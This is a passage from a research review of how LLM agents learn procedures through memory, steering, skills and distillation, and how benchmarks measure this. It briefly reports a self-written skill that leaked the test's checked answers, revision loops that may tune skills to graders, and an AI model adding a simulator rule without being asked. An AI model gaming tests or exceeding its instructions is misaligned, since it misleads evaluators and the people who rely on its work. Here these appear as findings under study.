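All of the systems above add something to the model's context. *Neural Procedural Memory* instead changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. The method starts from pairs of good and bad behaviour. If the agent has both succeeded and failed at an old task, the method pairs the successful run with the failed one. If the agent has only failed, the method separates the steps that repeated a command or produced an error message from the rest of the run. It then records the activations for each side, and the difference between them gives a direction from worse behaviour to better.

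For a new task q, the program looks up the most similar old tasks, combines their differences into one vector v(q), and adds a multiple of it to the activations in chosen layers each time the model produces a word fragment:

$$\tilde{h}_{l,t} = h_{l,t} + \alpha\, v_l(q)$$

Here h is the original activation in layer l at time t, and α sets the strength of the change. The weights stay the same, and the context does not get longer.

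Tests on ALFWorld, an online-shopping simulation and two other benchmarks used three small models. The largest, Qwen3-8B, averaged 30.6 without memory, 36.3 with steering, 37.9 with written workflows and 41.9 with both. The order was the same for the two smaller models. Steering helped, but written workflows helped more on average with every model, so these results give limited support to the paper's argument that text is a poor way to convey procedures. On BabyAI, a set of tasks in a simple grid world, however, workflows lowered the scores of both Qwen models, while steering raised them slightly. The gain from combining the two suggests that they help in somewhat different ways.

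For steering, the program must find similar old tasks and supply a vector for each new one. If someone deletes the stored activations, the agent goes back to its old behaviour, just as it does when it loses a note. A supporter of the strict view might still count steering as closer to a skill, because the model has nothing to read.

Procedural Memory Distillation removes this dependence by training the lessons into the weights. Salesforce's *Can Language Models Remember What They Learn?* describes a loop in which the model attempts problems that a program can mark, and the system stores the attempts. From several attempts at one problem, the model extracts strategies that worked and mistakes that recurred. It then groups similar problems and condenses their lessons into more general habits.

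The same model next acts as both student and teacher. The student answers a problem without help. The teacher, with the stored strategies and habits in its context, assigns its own probability to each token of the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The improved student then makes new attempts, which are used to refresh the memory. After training, the builders discard the memory, so the final model answers without it.

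The baseline is SDPO, which has the same student and teacher arrangement but gives the teacher only feedback from the current attempt. With Qwen3-8B, adding the memory raised accuracy from 74.4% to 77.2% on a set of science questions and from 47.9% to 51.7% on programming problems. With OLMo3-Instruct-7B, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 73.3% on the science questions and from 45.0% to 51.1% on the programming problems. These gains are modest, but SDPO is a strong baseline because it also trains the model on feedback.

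Salesforce also tested which parts of the loop mattered. A version that discarded its memory after each training step still beat SDPO, though by less than the full method. A version that kept improving its memory while the weights stayed fixed did much worse. A version that trained the weights while the memory stayed fixed also fell short, which Salesforce attributes to memory entries that no longer suited the changed model. This is the clearest case here of a procedure in the strict sense, because the final model has no notes to remove. However, the tests used question-answering and programming problems, which differ from long tasks with tools.

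### Skills that people write and skills that agents write

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) compared agents given skills written by people ("curated" skills), agents that wrote their own skills, and agents without skills. Each task comes with data, a sealed-off computer environment and an automatic test of the result. One task is to use river-flow records to identify places at risk of flooding. Agents without a skill passed this task in 1.9% of runs, and failed mostly because they improvised the statistics. Agents given the curated skill, which named the US Geological Survey's standard method and gave the function calls for it, passed in 68.5% of runs.

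The current version has 87 tasks and 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the agent's loop. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Li and colleagues tested self-written skills on only three combinations:

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
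| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-written skills lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points. An earlier version, from February 2026, reported a much smaller drop for self-written skills, an average of 1.3 points below no skills over five combinations.

The February and current versions differ in their procedure, models and many of their tasks, so comparing them does not show that newer models write worse skills. In the February version, the agent wrote down the procedures it thought relevant and then solved the task in the same session. The current version uses two sessions. In the first, an agent is told to study the task and write a skill without solving the task itself. In the second, another agent starts with an empty context, finds the skill in its folder and has to decide whether to open it. This arrangement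 is closer to how people use skills, but it can fail in ways that the old one could not.

Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs to see why they failed. In the Codex and Gemini group, 10 of 12 agents never opened or mentioned the skill, so its content can't have affected the outcome. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took up the whole run. In one case, the first agent produced and checked a correct 3D file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended while the agent was still saving the skill. When agents did use a self-written skill, they tended to trust it. One agent wrote in its skill that the measurements in a scan were in millimetres and included a conversion, and the agents that used the skill submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre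 reading, so this failure was partly due to how they had marked the task.

The audit covers runs that Li and colleagues picked for their extreme results, so it can't be used to estimate how common each failure was. It also doesn't explain why the Codex and Gemini agents with skills did more than 11 points worse than those without. If most agents ignored the skills, the two groups should have done about equally well. Missing runs could explain about three points of the gap for Gemini and one for Codex. An agent with an empty skill in its folder would have been a useful control.

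*Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) used the same three conditions on 12 kinds of investment task, including building a portfolio and estimating losses in a market crash. In the self-written condition, the agent had 12 turns to write one to three skill documents, reload them and answer. It reloaded them in 97.7% of runs, so the study avoids the problem of unopened skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score over eight models was 0.366 without skills, 0.528 with curated skills and 0.371 with self-written ones. The gain of 0.005 from self-written skills could easily be chance, and they doubled the amount of text that a typical run used.

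Skills that agents write for themselves help them little, even when the agents read them. This is not very surprising, because an agent that writes a skill before its first attempt can only write down information the model already has. In a smaller follow-up that removed a limit on document length, self-written skills added 0.039, and human-written documents added 0.066 more than that.

Bek and colleagues also evaluated the two parts of the curated skills separately. Each skill contained written guidance and tested programs, such as one that computes an optimal portfolio. Agents with only the guidance scored 0.422, agents with only the programs scored 0.561, and agents with both scored 0.528. Reading the guidance took up turns that the agents needed for computation, although the two groups with programs also called them slightly differently. On crash losses, agents scored 0.469 with only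 the programs, 0.086 with only the guidance and 0.281 with both.

Most of the benefit of these curated skills thus came from calculators. An agent with a tested optimiser can do something in 12 turns that no amount of advice would let it do, so it is fairer to compare self-written documents (0.371) with human-written documents without programs (0.422). That gap is about a third of the gap between self-written skills and the full curated package.

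### What repeated testing adds

Human experts test and correct their procedures, whereas the agents in these studies wrote theirs in advance and never found out how well the procedures worked. Bek and colleagues note that skills that persist and improve over many tasks might do better, but they did not test this.

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a template that identifies the task but gives no guidance. One agent attempts the task with the current skill, and a second agent reads the logs, diagnoses the failures and drafts one or two revisions. The second agent tests these and sends them to a reviewer, a separate agent that has not seen its reasoning. The reviewer rejects any revision that makes no substantive change or that the first agent never opened, because a better score with such a skill could only be luck. The cycle repeats until the second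 agent stops it or reaches the limit of four revisions. The instructions for this procedure are also a skill, which the system improves in the same way on a separate set of optimisation tasks.

Tao and colleagues compared several kinds of skill on 83 SkillsBench tasks, all with GPT-6 Luna in the Codex harness:

| Skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written before the attempt | 42.9% |
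| Written with Anthropic's skill-creator | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver, revised over two rounds | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% |
| Skill∞ with improved instructions | 60.7% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |

The same model wrote the skills that scored 42.9% and those that scored 60.7%, so the poor results of self-written skills in the other studies are not good evidence that models can't write useful ones. The models in those studies mainly lacked feedback. Even SkillEvolver, an earlier system with a fixed procedure, came within two points of the human-written skills after two rounds.

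More testing also seems to produce larger gains. On a subset of tasks where agents without a skill passed 12.5% of runs, one revision raised the rate to 47.5%, and allowing up to eight raised it to 82.5%. But Tao and colleagues had selected tasks on which their method already worked well, so the size of these gains will not carry over to other tasks.

Results also differed widely between fields. In mathematics, Skill∞ scored 92.0%, against 40.0% for human-written skills, though on only five tasks. In finance it scored 26.7%, below both human-written skills (37.8%) and no skill (28.9%), and in cybersecurity it scored 17 points below human-written skills. On tasks that agents never solved without a skill but solved at least 40% of the time with human-written ones, it scored 29.2%. A plausible reason is that an agent can't always tell from a failed run what it is missing. It can discover by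 trial that its program crashes on a certain file, but it is unlikely to learn an unfamiliar reporting rule by failing a test.

Repeated testing also lets the writer see the scores, so some of a skill's improvement may be specific to the test rather than the task. Li and colleagues found that the most helpful curated skills often spelled out the file format or property that the automatic test checks. A system that revises skills in response to scores could easily find such details. Since each of the 83 tasks got its own skill, the 60.7% doesn't measure how well a skill would work on a related task. Optimising one skill also used about 8.7 million input tokens, and agents without a skill did not get an equivalent amount of practice.

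### What else could raise the score

The added text might help regardless of its content, for instance by prompting the agent to work more carefully. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't rule this out and call for controls with irrelevant text of the same length. Memp comes closest to providing such a control. When the program picked entries for TravelPlanner at random, GPT-4o's average fell from 17.8 steps to 15.1, compared with 14.6 for the best search method. About 85% of the reduction thus required no search for a relevant memory. But even a random entry was a record of planning a trip, so it may have taught the agent how to use the tools, which irrelevant text would not do.

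The steering experiments had a better control, because they compared vectors from similar past tasks with fixed vectors computed from the whole dataset. One kind of fixed vector lowered all three models' average scores by 4 to 11 points, and another changed them by about 2 points at most. Vectors from similar tasks raised the scores by 3 to 6 points. In that case at least, the improvement depended on the choice of past experience and not only on changing the activations.

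Even when the content is responsible for a gain, it may not be a procedure. In the finance study, one task was to name the main risks in a portfolio, and documents alone raised the score from 0.023 to 0.382. The scoring program accepted only four labels, word for word, and the document listed them. When Bek and colleagues made the scoring less literal, the gain from curated skills on this task shrank from 0.376 to 0.079 for the six models that ran without serious faults. The best result for a self-written skill in SkillsBench has a similar explanation. The agent that wrote the skill had access to the app that the next agent would have to fix. The skill named the faulty components and every page element that the test would check, so it gave away the answers and would be worthless for any other app.

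The 16.6-point gain in SkillsBench is an estimate for good skills on tasks that call for them. SkillsBench accepted 87 of 400 submitted tasks, and its rules require that a task be much easier with skills than without. Its skills came from the best quarter of those available and averaged 10.1 on its 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The gain would probably be smaller in everyday use, where skills are mediocre and match the task imperfectly. Even in SkillsBench, skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

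High scores on separate tasks also don't guarantee that an agent can combine its procedures. Bek and colleagues had GPT-4.1 carry out a nine-stage investment job with curated skills. All 33 portfolios complied with the client's rules when each stage received correct input, but none did when each stage worked from the agent's own earlier output. The agent had misrecorded some of the rules in the first stage, and the later compliance checks found no violations because they used the faulty version. The study tested only one model with one set of rules, but those checks would have received full marks on a benchmark that scored each stage separately.

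Adding or removing an agent's memory simultaneously changes the wording, the length of the context and the information available. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to keep the memory in place and alter its contents, as researchers have since done with ExpeL.

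## Experiments that edit the memory

In an editing experiment, the experimenter changes only the contents of the memory and keeps the model, the tasks and the program that runs the agent the same. If the agent then acts differently, the contents must have influenced its actions. Suppose a coding agent's memory contains the line "After editing a record definition, run the rebuild script before the tests." The experimenter could replace this line with an irrelevant one as a placebo, or swap the two steps, which makes the advice wrong while keeping nearly every word. If the agent still rebuilds first as often after each edit as it did before, the habit isn't coming from that line.

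Most such experiments record whether the agent succeeded, not which actions it took. If D compares whole runs instead of single actions, then

$$\left|\,P_{\text{original}}(\text{success}) - P_{\text{edited}}(\text{success})\,\right| \le D$$

because success is only one of the ways in which runs can differ. If an edit lowers the success rate by 30 points, D is at least 0.30. But an unchanged success rate puts no limit on D. An agent might pass 80 tasks in 100 with a lesson and 80 without it, taking 12 steps per task in one case and 25 in the other. Or the lesson might rescue ten tasks and spoil ten others.

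### Editing logs and editing lessons

Zhao and colleagues edited the contents of four memory systems. The first, ExpeL, holds written insights and logs of successful runs. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a compact collection of heuristics, solution templates and code fragments, which it revises after every task. It also retrieves the three most similar earlier answers. ReasoningBank supplies only lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice. G-Memory, which serves teams of agents, holds written insights and two sets of logs, one collected beforehand and one from the team's own work.

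The main tests used nine benchmarks: four sets of questions on facts and science, two sets of mathematical problems, the household simulation ALFWorld, and two collections of website tasks. They covered 13 models, six of them commercial and seven of them versions of the open model Qwen3. The paper's abstract gives this total, but its description of the setup gives the total as 10 before listing all 13. The 10 seems to be left over from an earlier version, since *Ingest* (2026), an online note on the paper, reports that a revision added GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

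The experiment edited the logs, or raw experience, in three ways. "Empty" deleted the examples but kept the heading that introduces them. "Shuffle" put the steps of each log in random order, and "irrelevant" replaced the logs with ones from unrelated tasks. In one original log, the agent has to find out which of two men died first. It looks up each man, then names the one with the earlier date. The shuffled version opens with the message that the answer is correct and ends with the searches.

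The lessons, or condensed experience, were edited in four ways. The "empty" edit worked as before, and the "irrelevant" edit introduced sentences such as "Literature contains various genres and styles." The "corrupt" edit damaged parts of each lesson, and the "filler" edit replaced the whole lesson with dots, asterisks and dollar signs.

In both ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, removing the logs lowered success substantially on most tasks, and emptying them or replacing them with irrelevant ones did similar damage. Most edits to the lessons made little difference, and so did deleting the lessons altogether. These are some of the scores:

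| System, benchmark and model | Before the edit | Edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory, ALFWorld, Qwen3-235B | 78.4% | Irrelevant logs in place of those collected beforehand | 47.8% |
| G-Memory, ALFWorld, Qwen3-235B | 78.4% | Team's own logs emptied | 71.6% |
| G-Memory, ALFWorld, Qwen3-235B | 78.4% | Filler in place of lessons | 77.6% |
| G-Memory, ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 | 75.4% | Team's own logs shuffled | 47.0% |
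| ExpeL, HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | Lessons edited in various ways | 47–56% |

ALFWorld has 134 tasks, so Qwen3-235B completed one fewer with the filler and 41 fewer with the irrelevant logs. Zhao and colleagues also tested ExpeL with six Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The larger models completed more tasks, but editing the logs affected all six much more than editing the lessons did. In ExpeL the model writes its own lessons, so one would expect a larger model's lessons to be better and more worth using.

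One possible explanation was that the logs drew the agent's attention away from the lessons. ReasoningBank allowed a test of this because it gives the agent no logs. On the four WebArena sites, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse without any lessons, but it did about as well with corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons or filler as with the real ones, and in some cases slightly better. Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models were similarly insensitive to the edits. So at least for Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing runs with and without memory would have shown a gain, but replacing the lessons with a few rows of punctuation would have produced most of the same gain.

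### How severe the edits were

The edits to logs and lessons differ in severity, which makes their effects harder to compare. Shuffling or mismatching a log removes a useful example and also adds a bad one. In the paper's sample of an irrelevant log, the question asks for a birthplace, the agent looks up two mathematicians, and the final answer is "yes". An agent that imitated this could easily do worse than an agent with no example. The table hints at the same effect, since emptying the team's own logs lowered the score by 6.8 points and shuffling them lowered it by 28.4, though with different models. Either way, the agent responded to what the logs contained, so D was large. But the nonsense may have caused part of the drop, in which case the drop overstates how much the original logs had helped.

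The "corrupt" edit has the opposite weakness, since an agent could still follow the edited lesson. In the paper's sample, the edit replaces a few words with error codes but leaves most of the advice legible, including the instruction to look up a person's exact name. The filler and irrelevant edits leave nothing useful, so they are better evidence that the lessons' content contributed little to success.

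### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues trace the weak effect of lessons to the lessons themselves, the model and the tasks. To study the lessons, they collected WebArena tasks that an agent passed without lessons but failed with them. They sorted the failures into three kinds: the lesson distracted the agent from the request, the agent relied on an assumption that didn't fit the page, or the agent drew a conclusion too early. With Qwen3-32B, distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the site. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the mix varied more, and half of the failures on the map site were premature conclusions.

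In one case, a user asked how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including shipping. A retrieved lesson was not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited it, skipped the details page, reported $2,126.32 and failed. Without lessons, the agent opened the details of a different order, found a total of $365.42 and passed. In another case, the agent typed "Anker chargers" into a shop's search box, apparently without submitting the search. It saw unrelated products, applied a lesson about what to do when results are missing, and told the user there were no such chargers. The agent without lessons pressed Enter and found several.

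For the second cause, Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the model's output. They calculated

$$A(T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2$$

where T is the set of word fragments in one part of the prompt, eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents fragment i, and 𝓛 measures how improbable the model finds its own output. A(T) is high if a small change to that part would noticeably change the output's probability. In Qwen3 models running ExpeL, the lessons scored low in every layer, the logs scored moderately, and the record of the current task scored highest in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model has a bias towards its immediate context.

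This evidence is limited because the scores come from the last prompt before the agent's final action, and a lesson about how to begin a task would have had its effect many steps earlier. In the early layers, an emptied lesson section even scored higher than one containing real lessons. A(T) therefore measures how sensitive the output is to a piece of text, not how useful the text was.

The third cause is that some tasks hardly require experience. On two other sets of questions that require combining several facts, edits of either kind had little effect. On one set, Qwen3-32B answered 62 of 100 questions correctly with its memory intact, and between 63 and 65 after each of the seven edits. On the other, its score fell from 48 to between 43 and 47. With 100 questions, differences of this size could easily be chance. The model could apparently answer about as well from what it had learned in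 training.

### Whether the agents ignored the lessons

Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness as the causal dependence of an agent's decisions on its experience, but they measured success throughout, as the percentage of tasks passed or of answers that matched exactly. They did not count how often an edit changed the agent's actions. Their only other evidence is the gradient scores and a few transcripts, and the transcripts suggest that agents do use their lessons. The agent that skipped the details page did so because of a lesson, as it explained in its reasoning. If lessons cause an agent to pass about as many tasks as they cause it to fail, its success rate stays level even though it is using them.

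So the study shows that the content of these lessons added little to success on these benchmarks, which is a narrower claim than "agents often ignore condensed experience". To find out whether the lessons changed the policy, someone would have to compare the actions in the stored runs, such as how often the agent opens an order's details with and without the lesson about visible totals.

The agents may also have known the lessons already. One of the paper's sample lessons recommends looking up the exact name when search results are ambiguous, and another recommends adding context to a search that keeps failing. A capable model would probably do both without being told, in which case deleting the lessons would change nothing (p₁ = p₀ in the earlier notation). An agent that is insensitive for this reason may still be able to learn from text. Giving it a lesson it could not have known would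 test this.

### Erasing one technique from an agent's notes

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this. Its agent, Eko, consisted of the coding assistant Claude Code running the model Opus 4.7, a simulated body and a set of files. Thirteen copies of Eko each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with no assigned task. Each copy received a text description of the island and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and several platforms, the tallest called the Spire.

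Every hour, the program cleared the agent's context and restored the island to its original state, so only the files carried over. The agent logged events in one file and kept techniques and beliefs in another. At the start of each session, the program put a one-line summary of every logged event into the prompt, along with the whole second file, so the agent saw every recorded technique without having to search for it.

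After the 30 hours, each agent had one hour on a fresh copy of the island for each of four tasks. Thirteen agents with empty memory files did the same tasks:

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
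| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly, without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar overall, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | Similar overall, and every agent built higher than 4 blocks |

The two groups differed only in their files. To find out which parts of the files mattered, Cloos and colleagues chose three of the experienced agents and erased every mention of one technique or belief from each agent's memory. They ran the intact and the edited version of each agent five times on each task, for a total of 120 one-hour runs.

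Agent 2 had recorded that a hard impact of the rock creates new cubes. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so building a third requires making more. Agent 2 built six towers on average with its notes intact, and two when the technique was removed from them. Its scores on the other three tasks did not change.

Agent 1 had recorded that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump. Erasing this technique from its memory increased the time the agent needed to land a block on the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But the agent got more objects onto the Spire in the task that allowed climbing, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. A technique that helps on one task can therefore keep an agent from using a better one on a similar task.

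The command for placing blocks works well, but Agent 7's notes contained the false belief that it did not stack them reliably and that the agent should build towers by throwing instead. When Cloos and colleagues erased this belief, Agent 7 built significantly taller towers.

The model is less likely to know the lesson already here than in the web tasks, because the island did not exist when the model was trained. Even the island's designers did not know about the mid-jump throw. Another AI model had written that rule into the simulator's code without being asked, and six of the agents discovered it. Erasing a technique makes the model less likely to use it, but the model can sometimes rediscover it. One agent without experience built two towers and called that the maximum. It later carried the rock down from a platform, noticed an extra cube, worked out where it had come from, and finished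 with five towers.

The scores are also closer to a count of actions than most success rates are. An agent can't build a third five-block tower without first making more cubes, so the tower count is a fairly direct measure of whether it used the rock.

The experiment is small, though. The five runs of each version all test the same memory history, and Cloos and colleagues selected the three histories. With five runs on each side, the lowest p-value their statistical test can give is about 0.008, and only if every run of one version beats every run of the other. Twelve comparisons at a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 0.6 false alarms on average. The researchers also did not erase unrelated passages of the same length as a control. Agent 2's unchanged scores on the other three tasks partly make up for this, because a general effect of shorter notes would probably have shown up there too.

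### Copying stored outputs, including the errors

Agents can follow bad examples, just as Agent 7 followed a bad note. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieve earlier tasks and their outputs. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions from hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

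Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each task was to the retrieved task and how similar the agent's output was to the stored one. The two similarities rose together in all three agents, and also with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers call this experience-following. The correlation alone does not prove that the agents copy, since two similar traffic situations call for similar driving whether or not the agent has seen the earlier one. The curves also show running averages over a growing store, in which close matches become more common anyway.

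An edit gives better evidence. For the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own stored paths with the correct ones from the dataset. With the corrected examples, the agent drove better from the start. The gap widened over time when the store accepted either every run or only those a language model approved. This is consistent with the agent copying a poor path, saving the result and copying it again later. Errors in the initial store also hurt performance, which fell sharply within 500 tasks when Xiong and colleagues added noise to a store that never changed.

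They then compared four rules for what enters the store:

| What enters the store | Hospital records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

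On hospital records, the agent did worse with a store that had grown to 2,411 entries by accepting everything than with the original 100. The last rule, which Xiong and colleagues present as a simulation of human review, worked best for all three agents. The network agent's performance changed little under any of the rules, so the harm from bad examples varies considerably between tasks.

Agents also don't always copy what they retrieve. Some entries kept coming up for similar requests without leading the agent to similar outputs, which Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. They tested a rule that deletes an entry once the agent has retrieved it a certain number of times with poor average results. When results were scored against the correct answers, the rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. But an inaccurate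 judge can cause the rule to delete good entries too, and with a language model as the judge, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

### When the contents of a memory matter

Xiong and colleagues' entries are raw experience, and their finding fits the strong effect of logs that Zhao and colleagues observed. A log contains actions in the exact form the agent has to produce, so it is easy to imitate whether it is right or wrong. The Eko notes are harder to reconcile with this pattern, because they are mostly condensed experience, yet erasing a few passages cut one agent's output of towers by two-thirds.

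The most likely reason is that the Eko notes were specific and new to the model. For example, another agent's notes on climbing the Spire had ten numbered steps with coordinates and directions, which an agent could follow but could not have guessed. "Refine the search query" is neither specific nor new to the model. If this explanation is right, whether the text is a log or a lesson matters less than whether it contains usable information that the model lacks.

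The two studies also chose their edits differently. Cloos and colleagues picked a technique and a task that depended on it, whereas Zhao and colleagues changed whatever lessons the system had supplied, whether or not they mattered to the outcome. A few lessons could each matter a great deal without much changing an average over a hundred tasks. The age of the models is a less convincing explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 responded as weakly to edited lessons as older models did.

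None of the three studies tested these explanations against each other. A researcher could do so by recording the rock technique as a full log, a precise rule, and vague advice to experiment with the objects, then having the same agent build towers with each version. If the precise rule worked about as well as the log and the vague advice had no effect, specificity would be the better explanation. If only the log worked, the form of the memory would matter.

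Faithfulness in Zhao and colleagues' sense also doesn't guarantee good results. Agent 7 depended on its notes in the way they call faithful, and its towers were short as a result.

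## Tests of unprompted first attempts and repeated mistakes

An editing experiment shows whether a memory's contents matter on the tasks the experimenter picks. After giving an agent an instruction or seeing it make a mistake, the people who work with it usually just want to know whether it will do the right thing next time, on the first try and without a reminder.

Asking an agent what it remembers is the quickest check, but the agent can pass it and still fail to act on the memory. Suppose its memory store holds the note "Before publishing a release, run the full test suite", and a user asks, "What should you do before a release?" The question and the note share the word "release", so the program will almost certainly find the note, and the model only has to repeat it. If a colleague then writes, "Get the invoice fix out to customers today," the search may miss the note. Even if the search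 finds it, the model has to apply the note while attending to many other parts of the job.

Suppose the program finds the note for 95% of questions about releases, and the agent recites it 99% of the time when it does. The agent then answers about 94% of the questions correctly. But suppose the program finds the note for only half of real requests, and the agent runs the tests 85% of the time with the note and 20% without it. It then runs them before about 53% of releases. Checking only its answers would miss that nearly half of its releases go out untested. The mismatch can also run the other way, as it did for H.M. A fine-tuned model, for example, may have a habit that it can't describe.

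*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both knowledge and performance in agents that play puzzle games by clicking on a screen. In some sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol received a card that stated the game's rules. With the card, the share of rules it could state correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In 7 of the 16 sessions where the agent stated every rule correctly at the last check, it still left levels unsolved.

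A good test also has to score the first attempt, because a failed attempt often reveals what the agent should have done. A coding agent that forgets to run the rebuild script will see failing tests and may work out the cause again. A tester who counts only the final result can't distinguish this agent from one that remembered.

### ImplicitMemBench

*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 test items to score models' first attempts without a reminder. Each item is a short conversation in which the model learns something, goes through some distracting exchanges, and then receives a request that calls for what it learned. A third of the items test procedural memory by teaching the model a new rule. Another third test classical conditioning, in which a cue repeatedly comes before a failure and the model should start to avoid the failing action. The rest test priming, the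 influence of an earlier text on a later creative answer.

One of the procedural tasks defines a made-up operator:

$$a \,\Omega\, b = 2a + b^2$$

The learning phase gives the rule and one to three examples, such as 3 Ω 4 = 6 + 16 = 22. (The numbers in this illustration are invented.) Ten to fifteen exchanges follow about similar operations with different names and rules. The test then puts the operator in a new setting, such as a game that scores two dice with Ω. A player rolls a 5 and then a 2, so the right score is 10 + 4 = 14. A model that swaps the dice gets 29, and one that uses ordinary multiplication gets 10. A model that answers 29 fails the item even if it corrects itself in its next message.

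This test has to mention Ω, which reminds the model that a special rule exists. In another task, which comes closer to an uncued test, the model learns that a file tool takes the destination before the source, the reverse of the usual order. A later request to copy a file doesn't have to hint at anything unusual, so a model that acts out of habit will get the order wrong.

Qin and colleagues tested 17 models. These are some of their scores:

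| Model | Procedural | Conditioning | Priming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.7 | 67.0 | 49.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 75.3 | 64.0 | 49.7 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.7 | 41.7 | 48.6 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 43.7 | 45.6 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.7 | 35.7 | 44.1 | 43.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score and Claude Opus 4.1 had the best procedural score. The top five models averaged 93.8% on rules about surface format, but only 60.0% on protocols that combined several rules.

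The largest gap was between tasks that required models to hold back a usual response, on which they averaged 17.6%, and tasks that required them to adopt a preference, on which they averaged 75.0%. The hardest task was avoiding jargon after a user had seemed confused, at 4%. Qin and colleagues infer that models learn poorly from negative feedback. But the two groups of tasks also differ in subject and difficulty, and models score much higher on the procedural items, which also require them to suppress habits. Qin and colleagues also give 49% as DeepSeek-R1's score on its worst task, which doesn't fit an average of 4% for all models on jargon, unless they grouped the tasks differently for that figure.

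Some of the conditioning failures may be reasonable behaviour. In a sample that Qin and colleagues wrote to guide how items were generated, a tool named analyzer_v1 fails three times when a user asks for diagnostics. After two unrelated questions, the user asks for diagnostics on a different server. The model passes if it warns the user or switches to analyzer_v2_lite, a tool that the sample conversation never mentions. A model that tries analyzer_v1 on the new server fails the item, although many engineers would do the same. The finished items may be better than the sample.

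### Whether the learning is unconscious

The design of Qin and colleagues' benchmark doesn't support their claim that it measures "unconscious behavioral adaptation", because the lesson stays in the model's context. The text is about 500 tokens long, less than a page, and the model can reread the rule when the test request arrives. Models that reason in writing before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1, can also restate the rule in their reasoning.

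Qin and colleagues did test longer distractions. Average procedural accuracy fell from 58.4% with about 200 tokens of interference to 50.1% with about 500, and then hardly changed up to 2,000. Even 2,000 tokens fit easily into the context window of any of these models, so none of the lengths tests what happens once the lesson has left the context. Qin and colleagues nevertheless take the plateau as a sign that 500 tokens are enough to get past short-term retention. The benchmark is still useful because it measures whether a model applies a rule from earlier in a conversation when nobody repeats it.

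Language models judged 94% of the items, and fixed programs judged the rest. The main judge was GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the first drafts of the items and was one of the models tested. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as a second judge, the top eleven and bottom two places stayed the same, though both judges could misread an answer in the same way.

The human comparison uses five doctoral students in computer science, who scored 100% on everything. This is good evidence that people can answer the items, but not that people learn them unconsciously, since the students could have remembered the rules. The 100% is also puzzling for priming, where the score is an estimate of influence and the top band of the scale ends at 95. A priming score of 45 to 60 already counts as strong influence, so averaging it with two accuracy scores lowers the overall result. Without priming, DeepSeek-R1 would average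 73.0. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the models people were using in late 2026.

Qin and colleagues also tried adding memory systems:

| Model and added system | Procedural | Conditioning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with MEM1 | 50.7 → 27.0 | 35.7 → 63.0 | 43.5 → 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with MemAgent | 51.0 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 22.0 | 34.4 → 38.3 |
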